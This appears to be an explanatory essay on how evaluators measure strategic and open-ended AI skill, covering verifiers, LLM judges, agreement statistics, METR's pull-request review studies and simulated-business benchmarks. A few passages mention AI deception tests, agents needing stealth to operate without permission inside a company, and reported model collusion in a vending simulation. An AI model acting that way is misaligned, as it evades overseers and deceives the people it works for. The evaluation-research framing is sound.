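# Measuring strategic and open-ended AI capability separately from checkable skill

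## What separates checkable skill from open-ended and strategic skill

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from what came before. Given tools to run code or search the web, it becomes an agent that can work through a task over many steps. Developers and outside evaluators measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can score, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a software bug with tests that fail until someone fixes it. Much of what people hope to hand over to AI, or fear from it, can't be scored this way. For example, no program can mark a business strategy, a bluff or a choice of research question as correct.

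Checkable skill is ability at tasks whose results are easy to check reliably. Open-ended skill is ability at tasks where quality is a matter of judgment, or where evidence of quality is delayed, noisy or expensive to get. Strategic capability is the ability to reach goals when the result depends on other agents, hidden information or a distant future. Strategic and open-ended tasks overlap but are not the same. Chess, for example, is strategic, but a program can determine who won.

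### Verifiers and baselines

A verifier is a procedure that reliably decides, with little effort, whether an output is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones: algebra software for a mathematical answer, a proof checker for a proof, tests run on a program, a database lookup for a fact, and the final result of a game.

Verifiers are used for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a problem x and writes an attempt y. The verifier returns v(x, y) = 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Formally, it maximises the average of v over the model's attempts, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. RLVR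 is attractive because it scales. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that having people grade every attempt would be expensive and, worse, slow, whereas with automatic grading the main limit is computing power.

RLVR needs some successes to learn from, because if every attempt in a batch scores zero, training has no better attempt to reinforce. The check can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models both kinds of error, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. Even an accurate check can leave out things that matter. In its *Research Update* (2025), which covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, the AI-testing non-profit METR found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that functioned correctly but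 couldn't be used as it stood, because of thin tests, formatting or poor general quality. So "checkable" describes a question more than a field, since programming has a verifier for whether code passes the tests but mostly none for whether the code is good.

A raw score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A human baseline is the score that people of stated skill reach on the same task under comparable conditions. For *PieArena*, a negotiation benchmark, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 23 pairs of business students bargain over a job offer. On average, the pairs reached 87% of the largest joint gain the scenario allowed, and a pair of models can attempt the same scenario. Interpreting a baseline also depends on knowing who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to state how many people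 took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had.

Evaluators can also measure tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cautions in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering) that the 50% comes mostly from differences between tasks, and much less from luck on any single one. The model can do some two-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, so its horizon depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose.

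### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

The AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance can make a task quicker to check.

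Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
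4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond right and wrong.

His example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, the sort of problem that Google gave to its AlphaEvolve system. He proposes that when a task has these properties, training can take many steps and each step provides a lot of information.

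The evidence is thinner than the word "law" suggests. Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks and provide little evidence of how AI performs on them. The literature survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) has a similar limitation. It finds that work on self-play, in which a model learns from tasks it sets itself, clusters in verifiable domains, but where researchers work is only indirect evidence of what models can learn.

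In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws a similar conclusion from the history of computing. He argues that neural networks automate tasks whose results someone can verify, whereas hand-written programs automate what a programmer can specify. For an AI to practise a task, the environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Only the reset condition is missing from Wei's list. A simulated company meets it, but a real one does not, because nobody can restart a real company after a bad year.

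Both writers expect a "jagged" profile, with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Karpathy lists creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. He argues that skill at these tasks has to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation.

### Who does the checking

"Checkable" has two senses that writers often conflate. The developer may be able to check the task during training or testing, or the model may be able to check its own work while doing it. A contest problem with a secret answer key is checkable only for the developer. If the task is to rebuild an existing program that the model can run, the model can compare its version's outputs with the original's, fix the faults that make them differ, and repeat.

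Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers on this basis:

| Tier | Can the developer check it? | Can the model check it while working? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checkable | Yes, cheaply | Yes, cheaply |
| Developer-checkable | Yes | Not easily |
| Harder to check | With difficulty | With difficulty |

He thinks the gap between self-checkable and developer-checkable tasks is much larger than the gap between developer-checkable tasks and the harder ones. Self-checking makes a task good training material and also lets the finished model keep working productively. The model can write a set of tests and then put a lot of labour into improving its solution against them, so a bad decision shows up as a failed test and rarely ruins the project. On other tasks, poor judgment and unnoticed mistakes limit the result.

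This is an informal judgment ("it seems as though," Greenblatt writes), based on demonstrations and his own trials with models from early 2026. On the same informal basis, he roughly estimates a twentyfold difference in time horizon between METR's tasks and self-checkable software tasks that need no new ideas. If he is right, an evaluator who compares self-checkable software tasks with open-ended ones will find a large difference, but much of it may come from the chance to iterate. A fairer test of judgment would compare open-ended tasks with developer-checkable ones.

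### Ways of being hard to check

Being hard to check is different from being subjective, though "non-verifiable" is often used to mean "subjective", as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) does. Toner gives two counterexamples. Whether a certain reaction pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet set constraints has no single right version, but checking the constraints is easy. A task can be hard to check in at least five ways, and many tasks are hard to check in more than one.

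Some answers are expensive to check, such as the answer to the chemistry question. Greenblatt gives another example, a proposed improvement to a full-scale training run, which only costly experiments can test. Other answers take a long time to check, such as whether Wei's diet works or whether a forecast about next year is right. By the time the result is known, developers may have replaced the model that made the forecast.

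Results can also reflect luck as well as skill. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, with random demand and customers whose preferences the agent cannot see. Even the strongest models failed to make a profit consistently across three runs. Averaging over more runs reduces the random error, but halving it requires four times as many runs. This takes more computing time in a simulation and is impossible with a real firm.

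On contested tasks, qualified people disagree about what a good result is. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write benchmark tasks, advises them to reject any task with subjective grading and gives "make this game more fun" as an example. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats subjective disagreement as noise in the labels. That works if graders are all judging the same fact and some make mistakes. If they want different things from a game, their average mark reflects only the group's taste, however many graders there are.

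Finally, a result may depend on the opponent. The same opening offer can work well against one buyer and badly against another, so a negotiation score reflects both the negotiator and the opponent. An evaluator needs to test a negotiator against many opponents to judge its skill.

A task can also look uncheckable because the attempts are bad. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing one published AI safety experiment, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. Attempts by models before GPT-4o were so far off that a verifier would have had little to tell apart. Later models produced partial solutions, and the same requirements separated the better ones from the worse. This is only one task with three attempts per model, and reproducing a known experiment is easier to mark than choosing a new one. Still, the result suggests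 that tasks that are hard to check now may become easier to check as models improve.

### Five capabilities without a clean grader

Five capabilities run into these difficulties in different mixtures. Research judgment here means skill at choosing questions, designing experiments and reading results.

| Capability | Why it lacks a clean grader | What stands in for one |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | Results come late, mix skill with luck, and seldom show which decision caused them | Money left at the end of a simulated business, as in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues |
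| Negotiation | The result depends on the other party, so there is no fixed answer key | Payoffs under set rules over many pairings, as Zhu and colleagues use, with human pairs for comparison |
| Forecasting | The answer arrives only with the event, and one event says little about a probability | Average error over many questions with known outcomes |
| Deception | An evaluator sees a statement but not the intent behind it, and successful deception escapes notice | Staged situations where the evaluator knows the facts, and a judge who compares the model's statements with them |
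| Research judgment | The worth of a question may take years to show, and experts disagree | Expert ratings, or a list of requirements as in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* |

Some open-ended tasks, such as negotiation and forecasting, can still be scored. In PieArena, each side has a private formula that gives every possible contract a value, and a fallback payoff if talks fail. Suppose a deal gives the job candidate 30 points more than their fallback and the recruiter 20 more than theirs. The "pie" is 50 points, and the candidate's share is 60%. Forecasters use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

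A verifier can show whether an answer is correct, but a single negotiation or forecasting score can't show whether the performance was skilled. A 60% share may be an excellent result against a hard bargainer or a poor one against a weak bargainer, and 80% may have been the best available forecast for an event that didn't happen. These scores are informative about skill only across many negotiations or forecasts.

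*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also scores an agent on its funds, after a simulated year of running a startup. Such simulations can be reset and scored automatically, so a developer with enough computing power could train a model on them much as on maths problems. Training would raise the model's score, but the score would not show whether the model had become any better at planning outside the simulator.

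### Why one score is not enough

Separate measurement would be unnecessary if training on maths and code raised every other ability equally. Toner sees some spillover, for instance in models that learned to notice a mistake and backtrack, but says researchers have no principled way to predict how far it goes. It therefore has to be measured, and the usual benchmarks are poorly suited to that. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* compares current practice to searching under the streetlight, because benchmarks must run quickly and automatically, which limits them to clean, closed tasks.

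The bias probably grows with task length. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that long software projects involve more work with unclear goals or hard-to-check results, and that benchmarks rarely include such work because it is hard to grade. Long time horizons would then overstate how well models handle long projects in general. The argument is plausible, but the post supports it mainly with an impression that models do worse on manually graded tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) gives stronger evidence. It found that agents were strong where progress is easy to verify and markedly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.

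Some large decisions depend on the abilities where models are weaker. An agent operating without permission inside a company needs stealth to last, and a laboratory that hands its research to AI depends on the AI's judgment about what to try. A score that blends these abilities with checkable skill could overstate both the danger and the usefulness of a model whose strength is mostly in code. It could also fail to show a rapid improvement in judgment if the checkable tests had already reached their ceiling. Greenblatt believes that taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability, but that faster progress in pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, could change that during 2026.

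## Grading work that has no answer key

When no program can mark a piece of work, evaluators turn to experts, written rubrics, other language models, side-by-side comparisons or the eventual results of the work. All of these are less accurate than a good verifier. Their errors affect single scores and can also make models appear to improve faster or slower than they do.

### Expert grading

The most direct substitute for a verifier is someone who does the work for a living. The expert reads the task and the output, then gives a score, a ranking or a decision to accept or reject. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, used this method to test seven models on computer-based work from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled outputs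 from a model and a human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of cases.

This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. One comparison took over an hour. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work. It is also hard to hide the source of the work from graders. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

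Averaging several experts' grades reduces error if their mistakes are independent. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI agents against human review removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. Adding reviewers who miss the same mistakes would not help.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader marks one at a time to produce a count or a weighted total. This replaces one large judgment with many small ones, which are easier to make consistently. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies that compare LLM judges with experts, reports 89% agreement on whether individual statements in hospital summaries were factual. Agreement was 73% for mental-health counselling, where the rubric used more subjective language.

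A rubric covers only what its author thought of. Someone can list 14 requirements for reproducing a known safety experiment, but to write a rubric for new research, they would have to know in advance what a good result looks like. The score also depends on how the requirements are weighted. If ten requirements count equally, a report can miss the only important one and still score 90%.

### LLM judges

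An LLM judge is a language model that receives the task, the output and usually a rubric, and returns a mark or a preference. It is much faster and cheaper than an expert. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises the known faults of these judges. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Judges also favour their own writing, and later work links this to how familiar the text is to the judge. A judge can give the same work nearly the same mark every time and still agree poorly with people.

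Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Its grades matched the experts' less closely on work by the more capable OpenAI models. The researchers connect this to earlier evidence that models rate their own responses more highly. Evaluators can reduce this bias by using a judge from a different developer, and can reduce the effect of answer order by showing each pair in both orders. Neither step helps if the judge lacks the knowledge to detect a mistake.

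### Pairwise comparison

People often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to give either one a mark. The grader sees two outputs and picks one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into ratings. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Suppose graders compare the work of three models, A, B and C, 30 times for each pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly:

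| Pair | Predicted win rate for the first | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4/(4 + 2) = 67% | 20 of 30 |
| B against C | 2/(2 + 1) = 67% | 20 of 30 |
| A against C | 4/(4 + 1) = 80% | 24 of 30 |

The other two results would have predicted A's 80% win rate against C even if A and C had never met, so graders don't have to compare every pair. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. Doubling the strength adds about 120 points, so A, with four times C's strength, is about 240 points above C.

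Only the ratios between strengths affect the predictions, so doubling all three would leave the predictions the same. The ratings can therefore show that graders prefer A's work to the others, but not whether it is good. To follow progress over time, evaluators need a fixed competitor, such as the human expert's work in GDPval.

The model also assumes that a single strength rating per competitor is enough to predict results. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 20 times out of 30, all three would get equal ratings and the model would predict a 50% win rate for every pair. Such cycles are more likely where results depend on the match-up, as in the bargaining that PieArena ranks.

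Evaluators can fit the same formula to an LLM judge's choices and compare the two rankings. *LitReview Arena* (2026) did this with 500 expert-judged comparisons of AI-written literature reviews. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges generally agreed with medical specialists about the best model, but their rankings differed substantially. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.07, or practically none, for a panel of several LLMs.

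### Delayed outcomes

Evaluators can also wait and see how the work turns out. They record what the model produced and later check, for example, whether a code change caused an outage or whether other laboratories could repeat a finding. These results are close to what people care about, but they arrive late and exist only for work that somebody chose to use. Code that a reviewer rejected never causes an outage, so a strict reviewer can make a poor model look reliable. If someone repaired the work before using it, the result is partly due to them.

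Randomised trials give quicker results. In early 2025, a METR trial found that experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they used AI. At the time, the best models could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score solutions to 500 real software issues. The trial couldn't show which part of the AI's work was at fault, because that requires someone to examine the work itself.

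### How closely graders agree

Where there is no answer key, evaluators usually test a grader by comparing its marks with someone else's. The share of items on which two graders agree can be misleading, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts rated the explanations an LLM judge gave for its marks. The experts agreed on 66% of the explanations, but they would have agreed on 61.24% by chance. So κ = (0.66 − 0.6124)/(1 − 0.6124) = 0.12, which is very little agreement beyond chance.

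A more extreme case comes from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which tested a judge on 105 responses from recent frontier models. The judge passed every response as a faithful description of its material, including the three that people had marked as inaccurate. It therefore agreed with the human labels on 102 responses, giving a raw agreement of 97% but a κ of 0.

Several recent studies report how well experts agree with each other and with a judge. Besides GDPval, they include *DeepSurvey* (2026), on AI-written survey papers; *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), on proposed scientific laws; and *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), on conversations that exercise conflict resolution and project management.

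| Work graded | Statistic | Between experts | Between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Raw agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Survey papers (*DeepSurvey*) | κ | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Validity of proposed laws (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*) | κ | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82 |
| Conflict resolution and project management (*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*) | κ | 0.45–0.64 | Similar |

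On these figures, an LLM judge agrees with an expert nearly as often as another expert would. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) argues from earlier studies that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. That could make grading cheaper, but where experts agree only moderately, matching them is a low standard. High agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that their grades are right either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLMs and three human examiners marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. A version of κ for graded scores averaged 0.71 among the LLMs and 0.47 among the examiners. The LLMs may have agreed more because they marked better or because they shared the same errors.

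A judge can also correlate well with people for the wrong reason. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, found that its LLM judge correlated with human graders better than the graders did with each other. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and this wider spread produced the stronger correlation.

### What judge errors do to a trend

A trend depends on how often the judge passes bad work and how often it fails good work. Let θ be the true share of successful attempts, q₁ the chance that the judge passes a success, and q₀ the chance that it fails a failure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the pass rate that the judge will report on average:

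p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose one model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and another on 40, and the judge wrongly fails 20% of successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures. For the better model, the judge passes 48 of the 60 successes and 8 of the 40 failures, a total of 56. For the weaker model, it passes 32 of the 40 successes and 12 of the 60 failures, a total of 44. The measured difference is therefore 12 points, while the true difference is 20.

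If the judge's error rates are constant, it multiplies every true difference in success rates by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.6 here. If true success rose by 10 points a year, the judge would measure a rise of 6 points, while a test suite with almost no errors would measure about 10. A noisy judge therefore makes progress on open-ended work look slower than progress on checkable skill, even when both improve at the same rate.

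If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can calculate the true rate as θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/J. For the better model, this gives (0.56 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60, which is its true rate. Evaluators estimate the error rates from a sample that people have also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, they need about 200 human gradings to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited judge marks.

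The correction can fail when evaluators estimate the error rates on one model and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers, so the judges' mistakes were visible. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In one of the two subjects tested, sharing the error rates between models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

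Changes in the judge's error rates can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a new model still succeeds on only 40% of tasks, but its failures are more convincing and the judge now passes 40% of them. Out of 100 tasks, the judge passes 32 successes and 24 failures, so the score rises from 44% to 56% with no improvement in the work. There is some evidence that error rates change. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both experts and their automated grader agreed less on work by more capable models, because that work was harder to tell from human work. The judge in *EuroExec* made differences larger. An evaluator who wants to compare trends therefore has to measure the judge's errors again for each generation of models.

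### METR's comparisons of tests with human review

METR has twice checked how far test results predict a human reviewer's opinion. The 18 tasks in its August 2025 *Research Update* were 15 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and 3 from hypothesis, a testing tool. They had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the developers' tests and passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

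METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues for faults in core function, testing, documentation, formatting and general code quality. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was good enough to merge into the project without changes. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time needed to do the work from scratch. The sample is tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

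METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) addressed several of these problems. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project's code) without being told who or what had written them. The pull requests covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how noisy even well-qualified graders can be.

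METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this noise. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

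The study also shows how grader noise affects a trend. Acceptance rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than test scores. Dividing acceptance by 68%, the same correction as above, reduces the difference to 9.6 points. If maintainers never accept a bad change, more than a third of the original difference came from their strictness towards good work. The remaining difference is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5 points. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

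A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, reads the same data more pessimistically. Its author left out each of the five models in turn and predicted its acceptance rate from the others. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with a Brier score of 0.0100 against 0.0129, and the author concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five points can't support that conclusion, because a flat line can easily predict better when a real slope is small compared with the noise. Commenters also objected that the sample mixes top models with mid-range ones and stops before the releases that many users found much better. Accept-or-reject decisions also miss some improvements. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, METR found little change in acceptance, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

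### Why benchmarks contain few hard-to-grade tasks

METR could compare test results with reviewers' judgments only on issues that had tests, and it notes that these issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary software work. Most benchmarks are also biased toward clearly defined, testable work because it costs less to grade. Running an existing test suite on a new model costs almost nothing, while expert grading costs the full amount again for each model. Even GDPval, which uses expert graders, leaves out tasks that need communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge, and it gives the model the full context at the start.

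This can make time horizons too long, because evaluators choose tasks by length and, as the LessWrong post *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* points out, length may not be the only thing that makes a task hard. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks with clear goals and 30% of two-hour tasks with vague goals, and real work is split evenly between the two. The model's true success rate is 55%, but it would score 75% on a benchmark where nine out of ten tasks have clear goals.

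How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had GPT-5.4 grade the properties of METR's tasks and found that simple, measurable properties explained little of what made a task hard for AI. That is some evidence against a large effect, but METR had chosen tasks it could score, so the hardest to grade were mostly absent. The same doubt applies to the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with harder-to-verify answers.

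### Making tasks from finished work

In May 2026, *benchmarking real work* proposed a cheaper source of hard-to-grade tasks, which is to take them from work that engineers and researchers are doing anyway:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down the broad aim.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. An AI model expands the aim into a full specification and drafts conditions for an LLM judge, which a person checks.
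4. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. The LLM judge or the engineer grades the attempt.

The last step saves effort because an engineer who has just solved the problem can quickly see whether the agent's work could have replaced their own. According to the post, this should take less than 5% of the time needed to make the task. The post suggests keeping the total effort of grading a task close to the effort of measuring how long the task takes a person, which allows about 20 gradings at 5% each. Clear failures would take less effort to grade than borderline cases.

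The post describes a procedure its authors have been trying out but gives no results on how reliable the grades are. One weakness is that the specification is written after the work is finished. Part of what makes real work hard is deciding what to build, and a specification informed by the finished solution may give the agent some of those decisions. The engineer may also prefer their own approach to an equally good alternative. A second engineer could grade a sample without knowing which solution was the agent's, though this would reduce the saving.

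The length of such tasks is also hard to measure, because few developers now want to do a long software task without AI. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests recording the combined cost of human and AI labour instead. This lets people work as they normally do, but AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, so evaluators would need a new set of tasks every few quarters to keep the costs comparable.

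Some work, such as strategy documents and exploratory research, would still be hard to grade directly, because neither a rubric nor a quick human verdict is easy to produce. For such work, *benchmarking real work* suggests an indirect test in which the agent gets a large project with a fairly clear goal that it can reach only by setting priorities and managing resources well.

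## Measuring long-horizon planning

Evaluators use simulated businesses to measure long-horizon planning, the ability to choose actions now for results much later and to revise the plan as conditions change. The goal is to finish with as much money as possible. A program can calculate the final amount, but no single decision has a known correct answer.

### From decisions to a final balance

CEO-Bench, the 500-day simulation by Chen and colleagues, shows how this works. The agent runs a fictional software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large clients. Each day the program updates the company's cash, B:

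B(tomorrow) = B(today) + subscription income + advertising income − costs

If B falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise the score is B on the last day.

This is hard because decisions affect B late and indirectly. Each simulated customer has a private budget and a minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product meets their standard at the offered price. The agent can't see budgets, standards or satisfaction, and has to infer them from sales records, cancellations, support tickets and simulated social media posts. Costs reduce the balance at once, while subscription income arrives monthly and research projects finish at unpredictable times. Competitors also keep raising customers' expectations.

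The agent works one simulated week at a time:

1. It starts with its instructions and a memory file it wrote itself, because the test program clears the record of its earlier actions.
2. It queries the company's database, often by writing its own analysis programs.
3. It changes prices, spending and product plans through as many commands as it likes.
4. It forecasts its cash four weeks ahead and moves the clock forward a week.

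In the best run by any model, Claude Fable 5 spent heavily on advertising, development and capacity, and its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30. The balance then grew unevenly, with several large drops as the agent tried different prices and investments. The agent built a fairly small customer base, mostly from one group of individual users. On day 469, with $12.59 million in cash, it wrote a program to forecast the final weeks under different assumptions about how many customers would leave. In the forecast, operations spending fell from $35,000 in week 68 to $7,000 in week 72. The run ended with $12.63 million.

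### Results and baselines

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models ever finished a run with more than the $1 million they started with. The table shows some of the results and those of a simple script that doesn't use a language model.

| Model | Runs ending in bankruptcy | Cash at end of best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
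| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Fixed script | – | $15.76 million |

The script keeps its prices fixed, spends heavily on one customer group, adjusts capacity to recent use and stops optional spending when cash runs low. It had two unfair advantages, because it used the simulator's own table of which advertising channels work best, which the agents had to discover, and the researchers picked it as the best of 24 versions on the same simulated world. Even so, it beat every model's score with almost no adaptation, so a score in the current range is weak evidence of adaptive planning. The researchers also estimate that about $2.2 billion is attainable, but they don't present this estimate as a strategy anyone could carry out. They report no human runs.

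In YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, the agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money by completing tasks for clients within a simulated year. Repeat work for a client builds trust, which can halve the labour that later tasks need. About a third of the clients are traps whose tasks at least triple in size once the agent accepts them, and the deadlines become nearly impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, plus a scratchpad for notes.

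YC-Bench tested 12 models on three seeds each (a seed fixes the simulator's random draws). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 over $1 million. Only these three consistently finished above the starting sum. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven lost money. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two, averaged $394,000 by repeating the same four commands every turn: accept a task, assign all eight employees, start work, advance the clock. That is close to the scripted baseline, which always takes the best-paid task and assigns everyone to it. A modest profit in YC-Bench therefore doesn't require much planning.

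The AI-testing company Andon Labs released an earlier simulation, Vending-Bench, in 2025. According to He et al., all the models in it fell into loops of failure from which they rarely recovered. The current version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and the score is its average final balance over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the starting balance as $500 and the daily fee as $2.

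In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Vending-Bench 2 ranking with an average of $11,182, as TechFeed reported. That is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, a figure not based on the scores of people who played. In Vending-Bench Arena, a separate test in which three models competed, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly presents the $11,182 as the result of that contest.

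### Where plans break down

In YC-Bench, 47% of bankruptcies occurred because the agent failed to identify trap clients, whose tasks grew after the agent accepted them. The agent's history of failed tasks contained the evidence, but in two-thirds of runs the agent never wrote down a list of clients to avoid. The three best models noticed that the work had grown, recorded which client was responsible and mostly avoided that client afterward.

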